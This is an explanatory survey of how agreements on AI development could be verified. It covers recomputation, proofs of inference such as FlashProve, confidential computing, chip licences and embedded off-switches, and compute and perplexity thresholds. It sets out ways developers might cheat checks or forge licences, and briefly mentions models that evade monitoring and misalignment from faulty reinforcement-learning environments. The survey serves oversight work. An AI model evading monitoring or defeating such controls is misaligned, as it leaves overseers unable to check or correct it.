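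If the company supplies the hardware instead, nothing leaks to the verifier, but the verifier can't be sure that the machine ran the program. A chip that both sides trusted would solve both problems, but the draft design recommends that researchers put far less effort into making one. Researchers have hidden sabotage in a chip by altering the chemical treatment of its silicon, without adding any circuits. This is very hard to detect, even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms-control experts spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, but succeeded only with extremely simple devices.

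The design uses computers that are each trusted by only one side and has them check each other. A secure room inside the company's data centre contains processors from both sides, which repeat the same work and compare results. The verifier sends challenges in through a one-way optical link. Only an answer in an agreed format, such as "match" or "no match", leaves the room. Both sides have to trust the splitters and one-way links, but these are simple optical parts without any computing logic, so either side can remove one and take it apart.

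This arrangement could still leak a little information, because the verifier could rig its equipment to fail as a signal. Each failure would pass on one bit, so the two sides would have to agree on how many failures are acceptable. The whole system should also cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. The design's creator is still revising it, so nobody knows yet whether engineers can meet these targets.

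### Ruling out training without reading the code

An inspector might not have to know what a program does if inference and training differed in some simple outward way. Reuter and colleagues (2026) argue in *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* that they do. They call a data centre's work compartmentalised if it splits into separate jobs, each with a small input, a small output and a small amount of computation. Inference naturally works like this, because one customer's answer doesn't depend on another's. Training a leading model doesn't, because every step builds on all the earlier ones.

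The company first commits to a frozen copy of its model and its inference software. It should then be able to reproduce any output using this copy, the job's input and a limited amount of computing. Even a prompt of a million tokens takes up only about 2 megabytes. Reproducing a model trained on a trillion tokens would take about a million times as much input.

A company could try to cheat by disguising each training step as a separate job. But a step needs the results of the earlier steps as well as the frozen copy. For a very large model, those results take up perhaps 10 to 20 terabytes, up to ten million times the size of the permitted input. The inspector would only have to check sizes and fingerprints, and could let the company do the rerun on its own machines.

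Reuter and colleagues argue that no data centre could pass these checks while training a leading model, even with training methods designed to evade them. The margin is large enough that even considerable, clever compression would not close it. But the frozen copy has to stay unchanged for a long time, because each replacement could include the results of more training. A company that releases a new version every week would need another way to show where the new weights came from.

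### Proofs in place of reruns

With a zero-knowledge proof, the company runs its model and produces a file showing that the calculation was correct, so the verifier doesn't need to rerun it or send any equipment. In many such systems, the company turns the calculation into polynomial equations that hold everywhere only if every step is right. The verifier tests them at a random point. Two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points, so if d is a million and there are 2¹²⁸ points to choose from, a false calculation passes with a probability below one in 10³². The company adds random numbers to hide the secret data.

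For a language model, the company must prove that a particular model produced a particular reply to a particular prompt. The company commits once to a fingerprint of the model's weights, and each later proof refers to that fingerprint. If a test report and the proof for a customer's answer refer to the same fingerprint, the tested model produced that answer.

Until recently, these proofs took far too much computing. In February 2026, Pal and colleagues described the best ones as thousands of times slower than ordinary inference. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* mentions an earlier system that needed 150 seconds per token for a model with 8 billion weights, using a single processor core.

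In November 2026, Anthropic and researchers from EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare released a prototype called FlashProve. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) says proofs of inference could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development and show users which model answered them. The team tested the prototype on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model with 400 billion weights, about 17 billion of which are active for each token.

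Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that a single H100 can prove about 110 tokens a second. The proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in about 20 seconds. Committing to the weights takes 39 minutes and is done once per model. Proving took about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary inference on average, and 94 times as much at the heaviest load tested.

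Proving every answer would take far too much computing power, but a verifier needs only a sample. If proving a token takes 80 times the usual GPU time, a data centre that set aside 0.1% of its computing power could prove one token in 80,000. A company that faked 400,000 tokens would then have a 99.3% chance of getting caught. At two bytes per token, it could hide less than a megabyte of data in them.

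In practice, each token depends on all the earlier ones. To prove a token by itself, the company would also have to commit to the model's intermediate results, where a cheat could hide data. These results might take up 30 kilobytes per token, which would raise the total a cheat could hide to 12 gigabytes. If the verifier instead samples whole replies of 1,024 tokens, 400,000 false replies could hide about 800 megabytes. Either way, the cheat would probably be caught before moving much more than 1% of a trillion-byte model.

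FlashProve still has important limits, and Anthropic calls it "intermediate progress" (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*). The team tested it on one model. It has proved in Lean, a proof-checking language, that the protocol accepts only true statements, but it doesn't guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the program people run all match, so somebody has to check that by hand. The check matters because programmers of earlier zero-knowledge systems have made mistakes that let a prover pass off false statements as true.

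A customer already has the prompt and the reply, but an inspector mustn't see them, so the company would also have to prove to the inspector that the hidden text matches the fingerprints from the taps. And a proof covers only the work that somebody asks about, so it can't reveal training on other chips in the same building.

Methods that give weaker guarantees need less computation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) have the company commit to a record of every step of a calculation and then reveal a few randomly chosen parts. They tested this on a model with 7 billion weights. Pal and colleagues hide a few test tokens with known correct scores inside an encrypted prompt. A provider that substitutes a cheaper model gets those scores wrong. But with three test tokens, a provider that skips one token out of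 100 would still pass 97% of the time, so this method is better at catching wholesale substitution than small shortcuts.

### Trusting the chip instead

Confidential computing relies on evidence from the chip instead of cryptographic proofs, which take more computation. The data stays encrypted except inside a protected area, and the chip disables the debugging features that would let its operator watch or alter the program there. The *Confidential Inference Paper*, which Anthropic published, explains that an attestation can then show that nobody has tampered with the program.

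In an audit using one of the secure enclaves that Steinhardt suggests, the company and the tester could agree on a program and calculate its fingerprint. The company would load its encrypted weights, and the tester would load its private questions. Each would check the chip's attestation against the fingerprint before handing over its keys, and the enclave would release only the scores.

The method could also address the fear that governments will use AI monitoring to spy on people. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* suggests enforcing rules against misuse inside the protected process, without anyone collecting users' chats.

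As with any attestation, the verifier has to trust the manufacturer, including whoever looks after its secret keys. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, warns that these systems typically offer limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks. A data centre's owner can spend months alone with the hardware, trying to extract a chip's key, though sealed enclosures that record tampering would help.

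This may be enough for a hospital that wants to keep patient records private from a cloud company. It is much less suitable for an agreement between the United States and China, since neither is likely to believe that the other's chip makers would resist their own government. The workshop summary concludes that attestations from inside a data centre that a hostile state controls probably won't be enough on their own. Outside measurements, such as power sensing, would be harder to manipulate in some ways.

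Current systems also generally can't handle training or inference for leading models whose weights fill several terabytes of memory. Engineers are more likely to eliminate this size limit than to eliminate the need to trust the manufacturer.

### The first pilots

Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes two companies that are now putting parts of these systems together. Amodo, the engineering company that tested memory wipes, is building a pilot recomputation system with network taps and DiFR on a rack of Nvidia H200s. The pilot should show whether the taps can keep up with real traffic and how often a machine that ran the declared computation still fails the rerun. Those results would be more useful now than another detection rate from a single chip.

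Lucid Computing, a start-up, has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers in a research cluster and invited attackers to defeat it. The attack team is government-funded, controls the test plan and publishes its results, including the failures. This arrangement is unusually good because a company that designs its own test will tend to choose one its equipment can pass, and publishing a failure will save other teams months of work.

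Neither pilot comes close to the size of a leading data centre. In a survey, *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, writes that a pause on training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Verification tools would let operators switch the data centres back on.

### Inference only, or training as well?

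Most of these tools check inference, and Plan A would verify inference first and training later. Under an inference-only rule, monitored chips could run approved models but couldn't train anything. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, thinks this work is useful but warns the field against concentrating most of its technical and political effort on it. The alternative, checking that training stays within agreed limits such as a compute threshold, is probably harder but would allow some training to continue.

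Inference is a good place to start. According to the workshop summary, proving which model is running is feasible with current methods and commercially useful, since developers also want to know if an insider has tampered with their model. The rule might also be effective. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* guesses that recomputation would probably make training with current algorithms infeasible if it left less than 0.01% of the outgoing traffic for hidden messages. It also guesses that developers would need at least a year to find a way around this, unless AI greatly accelerated their research.

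But a total ban on training would be hard for a government to accept. It would block training of a hospital's small diagnostic model along with the next leading chatbot, and it could stop a developer from retraining a model to fix a dangerous fault. If engineers build tools that can verify only a total ban, negotiators who want a partial limit will have no way to check compliance.

A verifier can also use recomputation to check training. The developer saves the state of the model at regular intervals and commits to each saved state, and the verifier reruns the training between a few of these checkpoints. Suppose a run has 1,000 intervals and the verifier checks ten at random, which takes about 1% of the original computation. If the developer lied about a fifth of the intervals, the verifier has an 89% chance of noticing (1 − 0.8¹⁰). If the developer lied about only one, perhaps to train on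 forbidden data, the chance is 1%. *ReplayAudit* (2026) studies whether the verifier can choose intervals better if the developer also commits to how much the model changed in each one, so that the verifier can check unusual ones first.

Rounding causes more trouble in training than in inference, because small differences can build up over a training run and produce different weights. *Hawkeye* (2026) addresses this by reproducing an Nvidia chip's arithmetic exactly on an ordinary processor, which could also let a verifier work without the kind of chip the developer used. *OVIG* (2026) accepts small differences in the gradients and sets a limit on how large they can be if the developer is honest. A loose limit makes cheating easier, so the limit has to be based on careful measurement.

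A successful rerun also doesn't show that the declared training was the only training. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes how a developer might combine pieces of different runs and present them as one, or make up a harmless run to hide a forbidden one. It suggests accounting for all of the developer's compute, so that little is left for producing fakes. Inspectors would need to account for inference as well, since a developer can't hide much training in a data centre if the declared work there accounts for nearly all of the chips' time.

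Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually cover training too. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) argues that developers could prove how much compute a run used, and what kinds of data, while keeping the rest private. The goal is to add only a few percent to the cost of training, because no company would double the cost of a leading model to satisfy an inspector. Earlier systems handled only inference or a light form of retraining, on models of up to about 13 billion weights. With FlashProve's current overhead, proving every step of a large training run would be infeasible.

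## Should chips enforce the rules themselves?

Proofs, power readings and location checks only produce evidence, so a government still has to act if the evidence shows a problem. Engineers have also designed chips that would stop or slow down when their owner lacks permission to use them. Both approaches use hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are features built into a chip or its firmware (the low-level software that starts and controls it) that report on or limit how the chip is used.

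If a smuggler moves a chip that only reports its location, investigators may get a lead, but the chip keeps working. A chip that shuts down outside an approved country would be useless to the smuggler, but it might also shut down at a law-abiding hospital that had lost its internet connection. The Chip Security Act requires only ways to check where a chip is.

### Licences that run out

The simplest chip that can disable itself resembles a prepaid electricity meter. This method is called offline licensing, and *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) gives a detailed design for it.

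1. A regulator writes a small file containing the chip's identity number, a licence number and an allowance, such as 10¹⁵ ticks of the chip's internal clock. The regulator signs the file with a secret key.
2. The owner loads the file onto the chip. The chip checks the signature with the regulator's public key. It also checks that the file is meant for this chip and has a higher licence number than any it has used before.
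3. If everything matches, the chip permanently records the licence number, so the owner can't use the file twice, and adds the allowance to a meter.
4. The meter counts down as the clock ticks. At zero, the chip stops and looks for another licence.

A chip that runs at 1.7 billion ticks a second would use up this licence in about a week. The regulator can shut the chip down by no longer issuing licences, so it doesn't need to send an "off" signal that a smuggler could block. The chip doesn't need an internet connection, since the owner can request licences by email and load them from a memory stick. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a gentler version in which an unlicensed chip keeps running at reduced capacity.

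The length of a licence is hard to choose. Petrie thinks an existing chip may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits of permanent memory for recording used licences. A chip with 100 spare bits that uses one per licence would need licences lasting about 18 days to run for five years. A regulator who discovered a dangerous training run might have to wait that long for it to stop. Owners could also stockpile licences. A company that collected a week-long licence every week but ran its chips half the time would have 26 left after a year, enough to continue for six months after the regulator stopped issuing them. Petrie suggests that, before issuing more licences, regulators require an attestation that the chip has used its old ones.

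A manufacturer could deliver this design as a firmware update. Public documents suggest that Nvidia's H100 already has the necessary security features, and in 2024 Petrie thought an update could be ready within a year. But a smuggler has no reason to install an update that might disable the chips. Governments could make the update a condition of buying more chips, which would mainly pressure legitimate customers.

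The licence also has no control over a chip beyond how long it runs. Its meter counts down at the same speed whether the chip is answering a student's question or training a forbidden model, so the regulator needs another way to decide who should get the next licence.

### Thousands of locks on one chip

Somebody with the right equipment might defeat a single licence check, for example by disturbing the chip's voltage while it checks the signature. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, therefore proposes scattering thousands of small security blocks across each new chip. Each block controls an essential circuit, such as one that adds numbers or directs data. The block generates a random number, waits for the regulator to sign it, and then allows a set amount of work. When that allowance runs out, the block stops its circuit and the whole calculation goes wrong.

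A block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. If an attacker had a 99.9% chance of defeating each block, and the attempts were independent, the chance of defeating all 10,000 would be about one in 22,000. The attempts wouldn't be fully independent, though, because identical blocks share design flaws, so Petrie recommends mixing several designs.

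Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, doubts that 40,000 transistors leave enough room for defences against attackers who measure a block's power use or disturb its voltage. Nobody has tested this by building the blocks and attacking them. Ansari thinks that even a powerful state would find it uneconomic to alter thousands of finished chips one by one. It would do better to sabotage the design or the factory, which could affect every chip in a production run.

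### Limiting connections and speed

Designers could also restrict how chips connect. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of a group of 128 chips with fast links to one another and very slow links to everything else. Such a group could answer prompts but couldn't efficiently exchange gradients with other groups. Inspectors can get much the same result by removing cables, as in Plan A. If the chips themselves blocked fast connections outside an approved group, the limit would remain after the inspectors left.

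One proposal, which Ansari traces to a request for comments from the US export-control agency, would cap these outside connections at 1 gigabyte a second. If a whole group shared that limit, sending a trillion-byte gradient would take about 17 minutes. That delay would make ordinary training impractical, but INTELLECT-1, a much smaller model trained across scattered sites, exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes. A group that computed for 38 minutes between 17-minute transfers would spend less than a third of its time sending. A tighter limit would help, but designers would have to choose it years before anyone knew how good these training methods would become.

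Switching a chip off is a drastic response to a suspicion that may be wrong. Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026) looked for ways to slow it down by varying amounts instead in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*. They simulated an Nvidia A100 and restricted its L2 cache, a store of data that the chip's many processors share. When the cache took eight times as long to respond, calculations typical of writing an answer ran 80% slower, while those typical of reading a prompt hardly changed. Shrinking the cache to an eighth of its size mainly slowed the prompt-reading calculations. The added circuits would be tiny, but the results come only from a simulator, and somebody else would have to decide when a chip should slow down.

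### Rules that can change

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, are designs whose rules people can update after the chips leave the factory. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes placing a second processor between the AI chip and the outside world, where it can read all the data and instructions going in and out. A sealed enclosure protects both processors. If somebody breaks in, the device erases its secret keys and can blow tiny fuses that ruin the AI chip.

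An owner might use the second processor only to support a claim, for instance that training a model took fewer than a certain number of operations, without revealing the exact number. The same device could also enforce a rule, such as by halting training at a compute limit or when a model scores too high on a test of dangerous abilities. Under the proposal, the chip would be blocked unless its owner installed a firmware update perhaps every three months.

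Whoever approves the updates controls the rules, and that could be the chip's owner or a group of governments voting together. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes a device that accepts an update only if enough of the parties named in advance have authorised it. But an update could also change how the device accepts later ones, so a temporary majority might lock everyone else out. Petrie and colleagues include permanently allowed uses among the possible rules, which would give owners some protection against this. They are confident that some version of the design is feasible, but expect that early versions may have to compromise on security.

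### What is ready and what needs new chips

Ansari's study, published in April 2026, sorts 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use. Some have more than one rating because they come in easier and harder versions.

| Rating | Observing and checking | Restricting |
|---|---|---|
| Deployable now: prototypes or products exist | Cloud companies' records, recognising AI work in cooperative data centres, rough power monitoring, trade data, inspections | Cutting off cloud customers, export controls, rules that require companies to report large training runs |
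| Near-term: needs engineering but no basic research | Location checks by software, chip registries, identity checks on cloud customers, commercial attestation | Network limits outside the chip, wider controls on the supply chain |
| Needs research and development: plausible, but lacks a working prototype | Tamper-resistant counting of operations, proofs of training, flexHEG claims | Off-switches, remote disabling, licences that hardware enforces |
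| Speculative: no clear way to build it | Training runs that several parties must approve with their keys | Network limits inside the chip |

Everything Ansari rates as deployable works with existing equipment or ordinary paperwork. Embedded off-switches and reliable counting of a chip's operations both need new circuits. The H100 already counts its operations, but its counters are meant for finding faults, and an owner may be able to tamper with them through the firmware.

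A manufacturer can't add circuits to a chip it has already sold, and a firmware update can only give the existing circuits new instructions. Offline licensing can work on older chips because it uses security circuits they already have. A flexHEG might also work, since much of it sits outside the AI chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* estimates that engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Otherwise, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out, old chips will keep running for years with few or no guarantees.

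New chips would soon provide more computing power than the old ones. Petrie's paper on off-switches cites an estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every ten months. If that continued and every new chip had an off-switch, the new chips would provide half the total after ten months and 94% after forty. But old chips that hadn't broken down would be as powerful as before, and anyone who wanted to avoid the rules would look for them.

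For the mechanisms that need research, Ansari adopts an earlier estimate of 18 months to four years for development, plus four years for the new chips to spread widely enough. If work had started in April 2026, the chips would be widespread enough sometime between late 2031 and spring 2034. Ansari expects it to become too late to impose such features between about 2032 and 2036, as more countries learn to make advanced chips and developers learn to train models across scattered sites. If that happens around 2032, only the fastest schedule would finish in time.

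Those dates are rough, and the ratings are one researcher's reading of public documents, which may miss secret work inside chip companies. The ratings also go out of date. In April, Ansari rated software-based location checks as near-term, and by December Nvidia had announced that it would require them for some foreign cloud companies. The study advises lawmakers to fund research on the immature mechanisms before passing laws that depend on them, which still seems sensible.

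### Who holds the keys

Supporters want chips to enforce rules because inspectors are scarce and may arrive too late. A large training run may take only a month, so an inspector who visits every three months might discover it long after the developer had moved the model elsewhere. A chip that counted its own operations could stop when it reached the limit. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls offline licensing a "controllable pause button" that governments could use even after companies had installed the chips. Petrie and colleagues add that automatic enforcement could work against terrorists who don't fear punishment and states powerful enough to resist it.

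Enforcement by the chips themselves wouldn't replace inspectors completely, because somebody would still have to look for unregistered chips and broken seals. Ansari thinks a realistic aim is to ensure that tampering by a state leaves evidence inspectors can find later, since no chip will resist every attack.

Nvidia opposes building enforcement into chips. In an August 2025 blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, the company called such controls "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and warned that they would damage trust in American technology. It noted that its chips are used in medical scanners and air-traffic radar, and compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. It also cited the Clipper Chip, an American encryption chip from 1993 that gave the government a way to read users' messages. Researchers found serious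 flaws in the chip, and the government's access made users distrust it.

Nvidia has sales to protect, and the post is partly about secret controls, whereas most of these proposals would be public. But a single point of failure is a real danger. If one regulator held the only key, a thief could use it to license every smuggled chip, and destroying all copies of it could eventually stop every honest customer's chips. In 2021, Nvidia itself built a limit into some of its graphics cards to slow cryptocurrency mining, then accidentally released software that removed the limit from one model.

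Chips that enforce rules would also worry foreign buyers. According to PC Gamer, China has already questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors in its H20 chips. A chip that openly needed the US government's permission to run would be much harder to sell in China, and probably in many countries friendlier to the US. Ansari considers this political problem the main objection to remote disabling. Remote disabling could also encourage other countries to make their own chips, which would shorten the time available to impose any controls.

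One answer is to divide the keys among several parties. Suppose nine regulators each hold a key and a licence needs six signatures. A thief has to steal six keys, but any four regulators can stop the chips by refusing to sign. If a licence needs only four signatures, six regulators have to refuse before the chips stop. That protects customers better from a political quarrel, but a thief needs only four keys. An agreement that required signatures from both the United States and China would let either country switch off the other's chips. Petrie also suggests keeping backup keys in several places and using different keys for different batches of chips, so that one theft does less damage.

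Designers can also restrict what the keys can do. The main version of Petrie's security block stores no secret for a thief to extract, and its only job is to check licences, count and stop. Outsiders could study the published design and take apart a random sample of chips to see whether they match it. Some risk of leaks remains, because each chip must send out about 10 kilobytes of random numbers to request its licences, and a secret description of a new training method could fit in a message that size.

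A flexHEG is harder for a buyer to trust than a simple off-switch, even if its design is public, because the buyer must also trust whoever writes its future rules. Protection against theft may be the easiest place to start, since a chip's legitimate owner also wants it to stop working if it's stolen.

### If somebody can forge a signature

Most of these designs depend on digital signatures. Anyone who could forge the regulator's signature could write licences to unlock any number of stolen chips that accept it. Forging a chip's own signature would allow false attestations about its location or software.

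On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased AI models. The companies said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods meant to resist quantum computers. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods, so it isn't clear from their statement whether the weaknesses affect any signatures that AI chips use.

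Both companies plan to move their own systems to the newer standards by the first half of 2027. A chip may not be able to switch to them. Petrie's main design builds the regulator's public key and the signature-checking circuit permanently into the silicon, so changing either means replacing the chip.

Petrie recommends including some blocks that use post-quantum methods and others that use no cryptography, in case somebody breaks a signature method. In one design without cryptography, the factory stores 10,000 secret bits in a block and gives the regulator a copy. For each monthly licence, the regulator must supply 50 of the bits, which the block selects at random. After 100 licences an eavesdropper might know half the bits, and Petrie estimates that forging another licence would then take about a year at one guess a second.

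That estimate looks too high. If the block requests a different 50 bits after each wrong answer, the forger will sometimes know most of them, so they will need only about 1.8 million guesses on average, or three weeks. Storing 20,000 bits would raise the average to about 500 years.

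## What can regulators measure about AI models?

A rule has to refer to something measurable, whether an inspector or a chip enforces it. A ban on "dangerous models" would leave developers guessing what it prohibits. California's SB 53 requires state officials to look for better definitions. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* (Public.Law), they have to consider whether a developer can tell before training a model that the law will apply, how complicated it is to find out, and whether anyone else can verify the answer.

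Training compute does fairly well by these standards. Test results are better evidence of danger, but they aren't available until the model exists. A model's behavior after release is better evidence still, but it comes too late to prevent the first accident.

### Counting operations

California's threshold is ten times the EU's 10²⁵ operations. According to the National Law Review, SB 53 covers anyone who has trained a "frontier model", or started to, using more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations". Counting integer operations prevents a company from escaping the law by training with whole numbers. PolicyRisk notes that fine-tuning, which is further training to adapt an existing model, also counts towards the total.

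SB 53 requires every developer it covers to publish a transparency report when releasing a new frontier model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, meaning risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. According to the California Assembly's analysis, the bill sets no particular standard for these documents. A developer only has to explain whether and how it manages the risks.

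A developer can estimate the number of operations before training starts. To process one token, a model multiplies each weight by a number and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations. Working out how to change the weights takes about four more. A model with N weights that trains on D tokens therefore needs about 6ND operations. With 400 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens, that is

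$$6 \times (4\times10^{11}) \times (1.5\times10^{13}) = 3.6\times10^{25}$$

This model would be over the European threshold but at little more than a third of the Californian one. The number of training operations also depends heavily on the model's design. Llama 4 Maverick, the model from the FlashProve test, is the same size but uses only 17 billion weights per token. Training a model like that on the same text would take about 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations, under both thresholds.

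The formula leaves out the attempts a model generates during reinforcement learning and the compute that went into a different model. For example, a developer can train a small model on a larger one's answers, a technique called distillation, and the small model then benefits from training that doesn't appear in its own total. A law has to specify which of these operations count.

An inspector who doesn't trust the developer's figures could estimate the total number of operations by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and running time. But a chip's speed depends on how precisely it stores numbers. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, says that older chips do about twice as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, while Nvidia's new Rubin chips do 4.4 times as many. An inspector who knew how long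 the Rubin chips had run, but not which number format they used, could be wrong by a factor of 4.4.

### How algorithms overtake a threshold

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, released figures that pose a problem for anyone relying on these thresholds. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that were among the most capable in the world, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. An Anthropic employee later clarified that the total includes reinforcement learning. The company's very largest models may have used more. Kaplan also wrote that better algorithms had contributed more than anything else to recent growth in capabilities.

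SB 53 requires a transparency report only for frontier models, so a developer would not have to publish one for a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, just under the law's threshold, however capable the model was. The European threshold is a tenth as high, so it probably covers most of the capable models that SB 53 misses.

Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of his company's training compute had typically been too high. The commenter on backslashN's post had guessed 3 × 10²⁶ operations for some Claude models, and lowered the guess after reading the new figures. The old guess was above California's threshold and the true figure may be below it, so outsiders evidently can't yet verify who is covered, although the state wants a definition that, among other things, lets them do so.

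To measure how fast algorithms improve, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first put 179 models on a single scale, using their results on 38 standard tests. They assumed that a model of capability C gets a score of

$$\sigma\big(\alpha(C-D)\big)$$

on a test of difficulty D, where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0% to 100% and α describes how sharply scores rise on that test. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Enough models had taken several of the same tests for a computer to work out all the difficulties and capabilities together, so Ho and colleagues could compare two models that had no test in common.

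They then assumed that capability rises with the logarithm of training compute F, so that C = k ln F + b. Better algorithms raise b, which lets a developer reach the same capability with less compute. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, while k averaged 0.168. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of

$$e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6$$

This figure is very uncertain because k comes from only three families of Llama models. One family alone gives a factor of 4, another gives 20, and the full range is 1 to 50.

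If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls sixfold each year, a threshold meant to catch that capability has to halve about every four and a half months. After 15 months, a developer could match a model that once took 10²⁶ operations to train while staying below the European threshold. California's Department of Technology has to report by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, on whether to change the state's definitions, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. Even if the legislature accepted each recommendation the same day, the threshold would be six times too high by the next report.

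backslashN worries that Kaplan's figures are bad news for international agreements too. At the chip speeds used earlier, a hidden site with 10,000 H100s, which inspectors can't currently rule out, could perform 10²⁶ operations in less than ten months. How bad this is depends on how much compute the most dangerous abilities need, as the commenter replied.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected on 30 November that a proposed federal threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs was low enough to burden smaller developers, because leading models use about a hundred times more (EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*). Four days later, Kaplan's figures showed that most of Anthropic's new models exceeded that threshold by less than a factor of ten. California's revenue test is a simple way to spare small companies the heavier duties, but it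 also spares well-funded start-ups that have no revenue yet.

Measures of training compute also leave out the compute a model uses after training. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that laws about advanced AI assume larger training runs make models more capable, while companies were turning to "reasoning" models that improve their answers by working on them for longer. A company can let its model write a hundred times as much before answering without changing the training total.

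Compute is still a useful way to decide which developers should have to answer questions. It is easy to estimate, and Kaplan himself calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. But regulators can't conclude from an operation count that a model below the threshold is safe.

### Limits on how well a model predicts text

Kaplan was replying to a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, for a measure that improves when algorithms do. Most of a model's training consists of predicting the next token in a vast amount of text. Researchers call this stage pretraining, and can measure the result as perplexity. If the model gave probabilities p₁ to pₙ to the tokens that actually came next, its perplexity is

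$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i\right)$$

A model that gave three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 4, the same as if it had picked from four equally likely tokens each time. The logarithm of perplexity is the pretraining loss, and lower is better for both.

Pachocki suggested that developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to cross each limit until people are better at understanding and monitoring AI. He published OpenAI's figures even though they show competitors where the company stands. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes someone at METR who thought perplexity was a much better measure than compute alone, because so much of the recent acceleration comes from using compute more efficiently.

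Kaplan's main objection is that perplexity doesn't reflect anything a model learns from reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but o3 scored 149 on a combined measure of capability and GPT-4o scored 127. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a summary on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, adds that GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

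A limit might also lead companies to use more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement-learning environments (tasks with automatic rewards) and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some of the recent incidents with its models.

Companies could also raise their models' perplexity on purpose without making the models much less useful. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a model could be very capable without using the letter Z. Suppose one token in a hundred contains a Z, and a model that was never trained on the letter gives each of those tokens a probability of one in a million instead of one in four. Its perplexity would be 13% higher, but it could answer biology questions just as well. Larsen and colleagues would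 still welcome a perplexity limit as part of a larger set of rules.

Kaplan proposes tracking three things alongside loss: the overall capability of the finished model, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic tried to measure something close to the last of these in an earlier post, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The post estimated that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. But Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so a regulator could hardly use the figure as it stands.

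### What makes a test usable

Most of Kaplan's additions require tests of the finished model. A researcher can learn a lot from a rough test, but a regulator who wants to block a product needs a test that would give the same result if someone else ran it.

Chance alone can prevent regulators from measuring a model's effect. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, describes a way to test whether a model could help with a biological attack. Novices attempt a simulation of the key steps, some with the model and some without, and the testers compare their success rates. Suppose 10 of 50 people succeed without the model and 18 of 50 succeed with it. The model seems to have raised the success rate by 16 percentage points, but the 95% margin of error is about 17 points either way, so it may not have helped at all. With 200 people in each group and the same success rates, the margin shrinks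 to about 9 points. The larger test is much more convincing, but it needs 400 volunteers, and the developer may release another model before the test is finished.

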